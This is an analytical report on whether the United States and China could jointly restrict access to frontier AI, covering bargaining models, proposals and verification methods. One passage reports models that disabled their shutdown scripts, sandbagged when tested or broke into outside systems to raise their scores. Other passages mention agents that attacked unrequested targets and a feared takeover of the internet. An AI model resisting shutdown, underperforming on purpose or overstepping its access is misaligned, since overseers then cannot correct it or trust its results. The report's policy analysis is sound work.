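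The leader has the opposite worry, that it will lose its advantage under a deal. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib compare the two countries to runners in a ten-mile race whose winner gets $50 million and whose loser gets shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

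By this argument, the two countries have more reason to make a deal when the gap between them is small. But a small gap also makes a deal about development harder to keep. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months to catch up, so the leader has less time to respond if the follower cheats.

When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American progress. If so, a US slowdown would also slow China, and Washington could slow its own companies without a deal. But it could not restrict outsiders' access on its own, because they could still download a Chinese model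 a few months later.

Several proposals try to make a bargain acceptable to both countries. Three of them offer the follower something, and one threatens it.

### Chips for joint non-proliferation

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) has proposed the exchange that comes closest to a joint restriction. According to Newser's summary, *Op-Ed* (2026), he argued in the New York Times in April 2026 that the United States should scrap its chip controls in return for a joint strategy with China to keep advanced AI from rogue states and terrorists. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a debate with McGuire, he added that both countries should stop releasing powerful open-weight models. They would then supply AI to any country that accepted the same rule, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear power to countries that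 renounced nuclear weapons.

Mallaby argues that the United States had to choose which of two threats to counter, a strong China or the spread of AI to dangerous groups, because China will not help prevent the second while Washington treats it as the enemy and denies it chips. He also thinks the chip controls achieve little, since Chinese models are only three to six months behind.

McGuire replied that China already has its own reasons to stop the spread of AI that can make biological weapons, so the United States doesn't need to offer China anything in return for its help. He asked why China would keep its promise if American chips had allowed it to overtake the United States. He also expects the controls to hurt more over time, as frontier models require more compute.

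The repeated game supports part of McGuire's objection. Chips that China has already received would help it whether or not it kept the agreement, so they would raise R, T and P by the same amount and leave the condition unchanged. The swap would do more for compliance if Washington delivered the chips in installments, or rented out computing time that it could cut off. If the rented compute is worth 1 per period to China and stops once the United States discovers cheating, R rises to 4 and T to 6, but P stays at 1. With a detection delay of four periods, the lowest workable d then falls only modestly, from 0.84 to 0.80.

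*Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives an idea of how much of its compute advantage the US would give up. If Chinese companies could rent American compute through large US cloud companies, the American advantage would fall from a peak of seven times China's compute in 2027 to five times in 2030, or three times if China also succeeded in making many more of its own chips. Under strict controls, the advantage in 2030 would instead be 17 times if Chinese chipmaking did badly and five times if it did well. The concession would therefore reduce the American advantage most if Chinese chipmaking did badly, which is also when Beijing would most want access to American compute.

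Beijing may not want the chips enough to give up much for them. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, but Esposito and Sergi write that the Chinese government reportedly planned to approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. The Carnegie Endowment noted in December 2025 that China had wanted its own AI supply chain long before the American controls, and that Trump did not seem to have received anything for allowing the H200 sales. Washington has therefore already given away part of what Mallaby wants it to trade.

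### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two countries build frontier AI together by merging two leading developers, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one laboratory with more talent and compute than any competitor. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would split the compute for running models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that cannot run many copies.

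The proposal calls for sharing frontier AI rather than disarming because a country loses more by giving up AI than by giving up missiles. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but one that gives up frontier AI also loses the medical research and economic growth it would bring. A country that shares a model loses almost nothing, because it keeps its own copy. But each country might share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. A joint laboratory would solve this problem if it were the best in the world, because neither country could then have a better model of its own.

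That condition is also the proposal's main weakness. Each government could be sure the laboratory was the best only if it knew the other had no better one hidden, which is the problem the laboratory was supposed to solve. Chinese and American researchers could also take what they had learned home to a secret project, which might make cheating easier.

The leader would also give up far more than the follower. By Epoch AI's figures, splitting the two countries' compute equally would give each 41 percent of the world total, so the United States would hand over almost a third of that total. Goldstein and Salib ask for an equal split only of the compute that runs models, but even that would be hard to get through Congress.

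For outsiders, a joint laboratory could be worse than ordinary competition. The two governments would own the best models together, so neither would need to offer outsiders better terms than the other. However, Goldstein and Salib propose the laboratory to prevent a war between the two countries, and excluding others is not one of its aims.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself. They later pause AI development at the level of the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

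Like a pacing agreement, Plan A would slow frontier AI development, but it would also spread AI widely. Developers would publish how they train models, which would let companies in other countries catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind Plan A, thinks it would be terrible for a few companies or governments to have a monopoly on AI (80000_Hours, 2026, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*). A broad joint restriction would give the United States and China such a monopoly.

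The follower gets access to research and time to catch up, and the leader gets a verified stop to the most dangerous kind of development. Kokotajlo argues that the leader should accept the bargain because AI is more dangerous to its owner than a nuclear arsenal. He thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. If American leaders believed this, the game would be a stag hunt for them.

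The plan also deals with the growth of compute that Gan describes. If the agreement collapsed, each country could destroy the data centers the other had built since signing. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centers, or the United States might build its new ones in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. This would lower T, since a cheater would lose much of the compute it had planned to race with.

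Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to Beijing are the ones Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Each side can use verification to check whether the other has kept the terms, but verification cannot settle which country should be ahead. The plan's supporters put the chance of something like it happening at only 5 to 20 percent.

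### The threat of throttling

In October 2026, Salib and Goldstein proposed pressure instead of offers. To counter China's expected refusal to stay in second place, they would have the United States threaten throttling until China agrees to a mutual pacing deal. Such a threat could apply to trade in general, or only to the chips and rented computing time that Chinese developers depend on.

In the model, such a threat lowers P, the payoff China gets if cooperation fails. If P falls from 1 to −3 while T and R stay at 5 and 3, the right-hand side of the condition drops from 0.50 to 0.25. With a detection delay of four periods, d needs to be only 0.71. The threat could also persuade a follower to sign a deal it dislikes, because refusing would be worse. But it doesn't make the deal itself more attractive, so a follower that signed under pressure would keep looking for ways to become less vulnerable.

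Throttling would also hurt the United States, which makes the threat less believable. McFaul writes in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. He adds that China depends more on the world economy than the United States depends on China, so Beijing might still give way first. But China can also retaliate, because it controls materials that American factories need.

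### Rare earths as China's counter-leverage

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the powerful magnets in electric motors, aircraft and guided missiles. Deposits exist in many countries, but China refines most of the world's supply and makes most of the magnets. Opening a new mine and refinery takes years, so a cutoff would hurt buyers well before they could replace the supply.

China has already used this leverage to win relief from technology controls. In the Busan deal of October 2025, Beijing paused its restrictions on rare earth exports when Washington suspended its rule on affiliates. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls this a "freeze-for-freeze" agreement.

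The effect went beyond the written terms. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, the administration was holding back new export controls, and sanctions for Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the truce. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, dates the start of this "supply chain war" to April 2025. In Trivium China Podcast's *Nobody Knows Where the Line Is, and That's the Problem*, he discusses why China tends to target materials tied to American national security rather than take measures that would hit the broader economy.

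In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire argues that the United States would have the upper hand if both sides kept escalating. Washington tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen meeting, so fear of retaliation has not stopped it completely. But Rhodium Group expects that fear to keep the administration from fully enforcing strict controls. China's leverage may also weaken with use, since each cutoff gives other countries a reason to build their own refineries, just as American chip controls have encouraged China to build its own chip industry.

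Rare earths would give China, the follower, a way to punish the United States, the leader, for breaking an AI agreement. Without them, Washington could break its side and lose little beyond China's cooperation. But both governments already make trade threats of this kind in their disputes over tariffs and chips, and only a temporary truce restrains them. If China cut off rare earths over tariffs, it would have much less left to withhold should the United States break a promise about AI.

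## What each government would gain and give up

The repeated game used a single number, R, for what a government gets when both sides keep the agreement, but in practice the two governments would get different things. Both want to keep powerful AI from criminals and terrorists. The United States would also want China to stop publishing the weights of its best models, and China would probably want chips and recognition as an equal. Both would lose foreign customers and influence, and how much they lost would depend on which outsiders they excluded.

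### Mythos and the fear of misuse

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. The model could find software flaws by itself and combine several into one attack. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, it helped the developers of the Firefox browser fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average for 2025.

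These figures come from the company that sells the model, and they don't show how many of the bugs an attacker could have used. But a criminal with the same model could have searched the same code for bugs to exploit. Firefox's developers had a head start because Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public.

American officials worried about attacks on the financial system, which helps explain why the Treasury secretary became the main American negotiator on AI. Before the September summit, the Treasury's talks with Chinese economic planners focused on financial stability and misuse by malign actors, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times.

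In China, Mythos caused a different worry. Anthropic quotes a cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure.

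American officials feared that criminals would get Mythos, whereas Chen worried about models that American companies already had. Keeping such models from criminals would do little to address Chen's concern, because American companies and agencies could still use them. He would want either a US promise not to use its models against China or a Chinese model that is just as good for defense.

### The risks both governments name

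GCSP finds four dangers that recur in government documents around the world: cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and AI systems that their operators cannot control. The American and Chinese documents overlap most clearly on cyberattacks. Trump's June order uses a benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which models to review, and Chinese regulators now treat AI-enabled cyberattacks as a separate risk.

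The main Chinese document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on September 14, ten days before the Washington summit. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The committee warns that an attacker can now order a complex cyberattack in ordinary language, and might even build weapons that attack and spread by themselves.

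TC260 also notes that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. Anthropic makes almost the same objection to Chinese open-weight releases. But TC260 criticizes closed models too, because outsiders have trouble auditing them and users cannot adjust their safeguards. It presents both sets of weaknesses as technical problems and does not argue there for closing models.

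The framework also covers loss of control, citing industry reports of models that disabled scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke into real outside systems to raise their scores. Chinese regulators had already acted on some of these problems. A policy that three agencies issued in May requires developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior, according to Outlook India. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

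Chinese institutions differ, however, in how much weight they give to the risk of losing control of AI. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a report by a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because the think tank thought it unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested code-writing models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Brian Tse, who heads the safety research group Concordia AI, told Outlook India that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

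The Chinese list of risks is also longer. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean comparison, finds that it includes the catastrophic risks American lawmakers discuss, as well as others such as illegal content that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. If the two governments used this list to decide which models to restrict, Chinese officials could ask Washington to withhold a model because of what it tells people about Chinese politics. American officials would almost certainly refuse, so a joint list would have to focus mainly on weapons and cyberattacks.

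Even there, the two governments would have to decide how much ability is too much. The Korea Times reports that nine of twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but share no benchmark. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 review of the framework's previous version called the science of measuring AI safety immature in China and everywhere else.

Only some of these shared fears are reasons to restrict access jointly. Keeping a model from criminals makes misuse less likely, but it doesn't reduce the risk that a model escapes from its developer's test environment. A government that worried mainly about loss of control would benefit more from an agreement on the pace of AI development or a channel for communicating about incidents.

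### What the United States would gain

OpenAI and Anthropic already withhold the weights of their best models, and Chinese developers are the main source of strong open-weight models. The largest American gain would therefore be a Chinese promise to stop publishing the weights of models above an agreed threshold, which the United States cannot secure on its own.

Published tests suggest why American officials would value such a promise. Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model from 2025, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes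 with these developers, and the US government, which ran the test, is a rival of China's.

The United States would also gain time. Without new open-weight releases from either country, outsiders might wait years instead of months to get access to a new AI capability. American defenders would have longer to prepare, and American companies would face fewer competitors.

The United States would share this period of exclusivity with China, so an agreement would not by itself lengthen the American lead. It might do so indirectly, if stricter checks on customers also stopped Chinese developers from using American models through proxies. ChinaTalk compares these developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. If following American developers saves China about six months, holding American models back for another six months would set both countries back by roughly the same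 amount, and the gap would hardly change.

### What the United States would give up

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan promotes exports of the American technology stack. Anthropic supports this policy and counts worldwide distribution as one of four fronts on which the US and China compete, along with model capability, domestic adoption of AI, and stability as AI changes the economy. It expects that countries that build on American technology now will be harder for Chinese suppliers to win over later.

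A broad joint restriction would reverse this policy for frontier models. American officials who now compete for foreign customers would have to tell most of them that the best models were unavailable. China would have to withhold its best models too, so these customers could not simply switch to Chinese suppliers. But they would have more reason to fund their own alternatives and less reason to buy the rest of the American package.

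Lost sales could also weaken American AI development. Anthropic attributes part of the American advantage to a "colossal capital advantage from revenues and financing", which pays for compute. If American developers could sell frontier models only at home, they would have less revenue to spend on the next model, and investors would expect smaller returns. Chinese companies would also lose foreign revenue, but they have less of it.

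The narrow version would cost much less, since American companies could still serve any foreign customer they could check. They would lose some sales to small or anonymous users and would have to pay for the checks. The narrow version might even help exports. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that a reputation for safety and security could make American AI more attractive abroad.

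The United States might also have to give up some of its lead over China, since offering China chips or rented compute in exchange for cooperation would shrink the American advantage in compute. Much of the American debate is therefore about whether to bargain with China now or extend the lead first.

### Lead first, talks second

Anthropic makes the fullest case for extending the lead first. It argues that compute is the most important input for frontier AI, and that Chinese developers are close behind only because they smuggle American chips, rent them abroad and distill American models. It says that if Washington closed these routes, the United States could lead by 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

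By this argument, a large American lead would help safety in two ways. Companies with a rival close behind feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. A longer lead would let both be more cautious. It would also give the United States more leverage over Beijing. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese safety experts now, but it thinks talks are most likely to be productive when the American lead is large.

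Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the question on September 12 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

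Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that these three steps need not follow strictly in this order. But he also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

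Amodei thinks that widening the American lead over China in the next three to five years could leave more room to negotiate limits later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The first agreements would be narrow, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a duty to test powerful models before release. A speed limit on AI that improves itself might follow. At the end of November, in the sequel *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident channel with China and again wanted to hold "the line on export controls".

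A narrow joint restriction could include a ban on AI help with biological weapons. A broad one would conflict with almost everything else in Anthropic's strategy, because Anthropic wants American companies to supply the rest of the world and wants China excluded.

Critics doubt that the United States can build such a lead or keep it. Brundage and Werner wrote in 2025 that chip controls had slowed China's progress toward very powerful AI but would not stop it. They think China has enough skilled engineers, and that ten times the compute yields much less than ten times the performance. Anthropic replies that compute is also used to run the experiments that lead to better methods, so an advantage in compute grows over time. The record since 2022 cannot settle this dispute, because Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad for most of that period. The November rule on remote access will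 be a better test, if Washington enforces it.

A large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he cites a warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might attack American interests or move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that it was running out of time to act. Brundage and Werner add that Beijing might cut corners on safety if it saw American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule. They recommend that Washington reassure China on this point while continuing to compete.

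Bauschard also asks what the two countries are competing to lead in. One might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals, and having a highly ranked model does not by itself give a country more drones. This matters for a joint restriction because a government that measures its position by how widely people use its AI has more to lose from turning customers away than one that measures it by its best model.

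The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, thinks the US lead over China could never be long enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead, so it would probably need an international deal. He wants American companies to pause their AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious.

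The timetable is a particular problem for keeping AI from criminals. If Amodei is right that a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and open-weight models continue to follow four to seven months behind, anyone could start downloading models with comparable abilities sometime between July 2027 and April 2028. Widening the US lead for three to five years would take until at least September 2029. Both the forecast and the lag could be wrong, but if they are roughly right, an agreement on open-weight models would have to come well before the United States finished widening its lead.

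The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* raises a related objection to Amodei's preference for a closed group of democratic states. A pathogen designed with AI would threaten people inside and outside the group, so China's cooperation against this danger is useful whichever country is ahead in AI.

Beijing treated Amodei's September essay as hostile. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

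A Global Times article republished by People's Daily, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), also attributed Amodei's position to commercial interests. Anthropic does compete with Chinese developers and, as The Indian Express notes, is preparing to sell shares to the public. These interests are a reason to check its claims, but they don't make the claims false. The Chinese reaction also shows a drawback of putting the US lead first. If the Americans who most want safety talks also want to hold China back, Chinese officials can dismiss the talks as part of that effort.

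The White House has followed only part of Amodei's advice. It tightened chip controls in November, but Trump had earlier called the push for government to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reports.

### What China would gain

China's most visible gain would be equal status. Under the lead-first plan, China would negotiate while behind in AI, under rules the democracies had already set. A joint restriction would need China's consent to every important term, and the United States would be admitting that it could not keep frontier AI from others alone. Bessent's idea of rolling out American practices to the world would offer China much less equality.

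Chinese officials, however, do not publicly ask to manage AI jointly with Washington. Three days after Amodei's essay, Guo said that no single country or company could solve the problem and that the United Nations should have the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He called for "true multilateralism". Beijing may still value being one of only two countries that matter in AI, but the evidence is indirect, such as its objections to American claims of leadership.

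Relief from chip controls would be worth more to China in practice. TC260 lists export controls among the safety risks of AI, because "certain countries" could use them to cut off chips, software and services. This lets Chinese negotiators present removing chip controls as a safety measure. American negotiators would probably not accept the argument, since many of them see the controls as protection against dangerous AI in Chinese hands.

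Chinese companies seem to want American chips more than their government does. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled chips "huge, really huge". It also says that the claims in China that the controls are futile come mainly from officials and state media, who may hope to influence American policy. But Beijing's reluctance to approve H200 purchases suggests that its doubts about American chips are at least partly real.

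The third gain would be protection from misuse inside China, where criminals can download open-weight models. Beijing could get most of this protection without an agreement, by requiring licenses for its own developers' releases. An American promise would add little direct protection, because American companies already do not release the weights of their best models and do not officially serve China.

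The American promise would matter commercially because it would stop American companies from releasing open-weight models to win over developers who had built on Chinese ones.

### Open weights and China's influence abroad

In exchange for these gains, China would give up its most successful form of AI export, open-source models. The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng describes these models in *China's AI Strategy* (Di) as a way to draw foreign developers and poorer countries toward China. He compares this to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists won the rural areas before they took the cities. Di wants the state to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI early.

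Di is a scholar and does not speak for the government, but Chinese policy resembles parts of his advice. If officials share his reasoning, exclusivity is worth less to China than to the United States. Di thinks American companies are spending heavily to pursue superhuman AI and that their bubble will burst, while China earns practical returns from specialized systems. A country with that strategy wants many users, including those a broad restriction would exclude.

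Open weights appeal particularly to poorer countries. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't need to send its data abroad, and no foreign government can switch the model off. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, Anthropic expects this flexibility, together with low prices, to help Chinese suppliers spread in the Global South. China could instead offer these customers hosted access, which its October draft would leave unrestricted, but it would then have the same power to cut them off that Washington used in June.

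The commercial value of open weights is less certain. Chinese models are the dominant base for other developers' work on Hugging Face, but Anthropic reports that large businesses adopt them less than closed frontier models and that investors worry about how their developers will make money. Some Chinese companies are already closing their best models and might welcome a rule that let them charge for access. The Chinese government would then lose influence abroad while its companies gained revenue, so their interests could diverge.

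### China's promise to developing countries

Xi has called for an AI governance framework among Global South countries and presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI, according to KPBS. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which TC260 describes as an authoritative and open platform through which countries should coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards.

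A broad joint restriction would contradict this offer. ETV Bharat reports that Guo has called AI a "precious asset shared by all humanity". Governments excluded from a two-country deal would quote this back to him. The United States would also disappoint its partners, but the Trump administration has never promised equal access for everyone.

Beijing could defend the narrow version more easily. In the same statement, Guo said China was improving its laws and rules to prevent "abuse and misuse". China could tell its partners that it was closing only the most dangerous models and would still serve their governments and businesses. Those partners would no longer be able to run the best models themselves, but they would keep some access.

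### How the two lists compare

| | Narrow version, against criminals and terrorists | Broad version, also against other states and their companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States gains | An end to new Chinese open-weight models above the threshold | The same, plus longer exclusivity shared with China |
| United States gives up | Some customers it cannot check | Most foreign sales of frontier models |
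| China gains | Protection from American open-weight competitors, a say over the rules | The same, plus status as one of two suppliers |
| China gives up | Open-weight frontier releases | Hosted sales as well, and its standing among developing countries |

The table omits chip relief because in either version it would depend on what the two governments negotiated. Without chip relief, the narrow version would require more of China than of the United States, because Chinese developers would have to change how they release their best models while the leading American developers continued much as before. Under the broad version, the United States would probably lose more money and China more influence. An American negotiator who offered only the narrow version, without chip relief, would be asking China to make most of the concessions for an outcome that the United States wants more.

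The two governments' interests are closest on misuse by terrorists, since neither gains if a small group can build a pathogen or shut down a power grid. They would find it harder to agree on hackers who work for a government, because each would want the other's hackers on the list of excluded groups but not its own. GCSP notes that government analysts have already caught hostile states using frontier models to automate cyberattacks, and Anthropic accuses the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to hack governments and companies around the world.

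The two governments would also disagree about which states to exclude. Countries that Washington regards as hostile, such as Russia and Iran, are often China's partners. In Anthropic's preferred future, Chinese AI companies sell abroad only to "a narrow group of autocracies", and under a broad restriction China would have to give up even those customers. China might want the United States to deny access to Japan or Taiwan, which no American administration is likely to do.

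American allies would pose a particular problem for Washington, because both its chip supply and Amodei's plan depend on them. China has less reason to protect their access, and might even welcome an agreement that divided them from the United States. If Washington exempted its allies, Beijing would want the same exemption for its own partners, and with so many exemptions the restriction would exclude few states.

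The two governments' interests diverge most over ordinary customers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the belief that whoever first builds human-level AI wins everything, but even governments that reject this belief want to sell their technology abroad. A hospital or government ministry in Egypt poses little danger to either country, so if both refused to serve it, each would lose a customer and be about as safe as before.

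## How each side would check the other

Each government would need to know that the other was denying access to the outsiders they had agreed to exclude. A joint restriction would consist of several promises, and breaches of some would take longer to detect than breaches of others. The other side would quickly notice published weights or open sales, but a private sale or secret training could stay hidden for years.

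If a Chinese developer published a model's weights, American officials could run the agreed test on them without relying on anyone's report. To check hosted access, either government could have its own people pose as, say, a Brazilian company and apply to the other country's developers for access, to see whether they were accepted. These applications would reveal no more about a developer than any customer learns. The method resembles a sting operation, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists among 28 ways to check a ban on AI research.

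Weak security may be the hardest breach to detect, because even the developer may not realize it is in breach. Secret training would breach only a pacing agreement, but it would matter a little for an access agreement too, because nobody can test a model they don't know about.

| Breach | How the other government could find out | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a covered model's weights | Downloading them | Hours or days |
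| Openly selling hosted access to excluded customers | Test applications | Days or weeks |
| Testing a model too leniently | Testing it again after release | Weeks, too late for open weights |
| Serving one foreign customer in secret | Intelligence, whistleblowers | Months or years |
| Storing weights insecurely | Inspection, or news of a theft | Possibly never |
| Training in secret (pacing agreement only) | Chip records, intelligence, whistleblowers | Months or years |

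### Counting chips

The simplest way to learn more is to inspect declared data centers. Each government would list its sites, and foreign inspectors would visit them, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that this could begin immediately because it needs no new technology. Inspectors would learn how much compute a site holds but not what the chips are doing. They would also walk through buildings that may house military work.

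A chip register lists each chip's type, serial number and location. Governments can compare it with sales records, which is practical because so few companies make the chips. But a complete register would also give each government a map of the other's AI infrastructure, which would be useful in a war.

Chips might one day report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers at known places, and the delay would set a maximum distance between them. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. This would reveal only a rough location and would not require inspectors to visit the owner, but today's chips are not secure enough against tampering. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a version able to withstand tampering by a capable state would take two to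 five years to develop. As of November 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors would need records to find out what the chips are computing. Under what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data center logs every job, and inspectors rerun a sample to check the log. If the logged jobs account for nearly all the hours the chips could have run, too few hours are left for a forbidden training run.

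For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose inspectors can account for 7 million of them. At 40 percent of top speed, the other 200,000 chip-hours could provide about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the agreement banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, inspectors could rule out a violation after one such month but not after four, when the unexplained total would exceed the limit.

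Rerunning jobs exposes a developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. The two countries would need a data center that both trusted to keep those secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Other methods expose less. Training a model across many chips requires much faster connections between them than running it does, so limiting connection speeds could allow a site to run models but not train them. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. They also describe a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside each AI chip and check its work without revealing the details. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

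However, these methods would be of limited use for verifying a joint restriction on access. Slower connections would confirm that a data center was serving users, but not who the users were. To check that, inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a model and monitor how people used it. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult, and suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data center and then watching that center closely.

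The two governments would also have to check each other's capability tests. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that could run only code both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. It could also confirm that the model tested was the one the developer later offered to customers. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this soon but doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a capable state. The two governments would still have to agree on how long and how hard to test.

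### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

Each side's intelligence agencies could look for violations without the other's permission. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide, and that agencies could probably find ones a tenth that size. For smaller sites, governments would depend more on sales records and inspections. Satellites can't show who is using a model, so an agency that suspected a secret customer would need intercepted messages or a source inside the company.

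Inspectors could also interview engineers and officials. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests the home government might oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, though people may say less with an official in the room.

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find secret projects. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects to people who report financial wrongdoing. It has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for informants and their families. Whistleblowers may be the best check on secret customers, because somebody at the developer has to manage the account. They would probably come forward less often in China, where reporting a company to a foreign government is far more dangerous. Neither government could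 control what else an informant revealed.

Full-time auditors inside AI companies would see more than visiting inspectors. The American companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors, but not Chinese auditors. Scher also proposes an AI system that would read a company's code and report only suspected violations. It would expose less of the company's information than a human reader would, but both governments would have to trust it.

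Scher wrote or co-wrote all three of these reports at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors a halt to AI development and so has an incentive to believe verification is feasible. But Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the vast majority of the methods they cover still need years of research, and Scher wrote in 2026 that some of his 28 methods were not ready either. The methods that are ready, such as visits and interviews, require the most trust.

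### Why good inspections can be dangerous

The two governments might refuse to use even perfect verification methods. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, since a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect. But inspections can reveal more than compliance. For example, inspectors who confirm that a military base has no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

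A deal is possible only if some level of inspection would catch cheating often enough to deter it without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather break the deal and use what it has learned.

Coe and Vaynman first work out when a deal can hold without inspections, with each state relying on its own spies. Suppose that a state that cheats pays a cost c in each period and succeeds in arming itself with probability p. If it fails, the other state discovers the attempt with probability q. Let S be what the two states together gain from having a deal, and G what successful arming would be worth to the cheater. With d as the weight of the next period, as before, a deal can hold if

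d[p + q(1 − p)]S ≥ dpG − c

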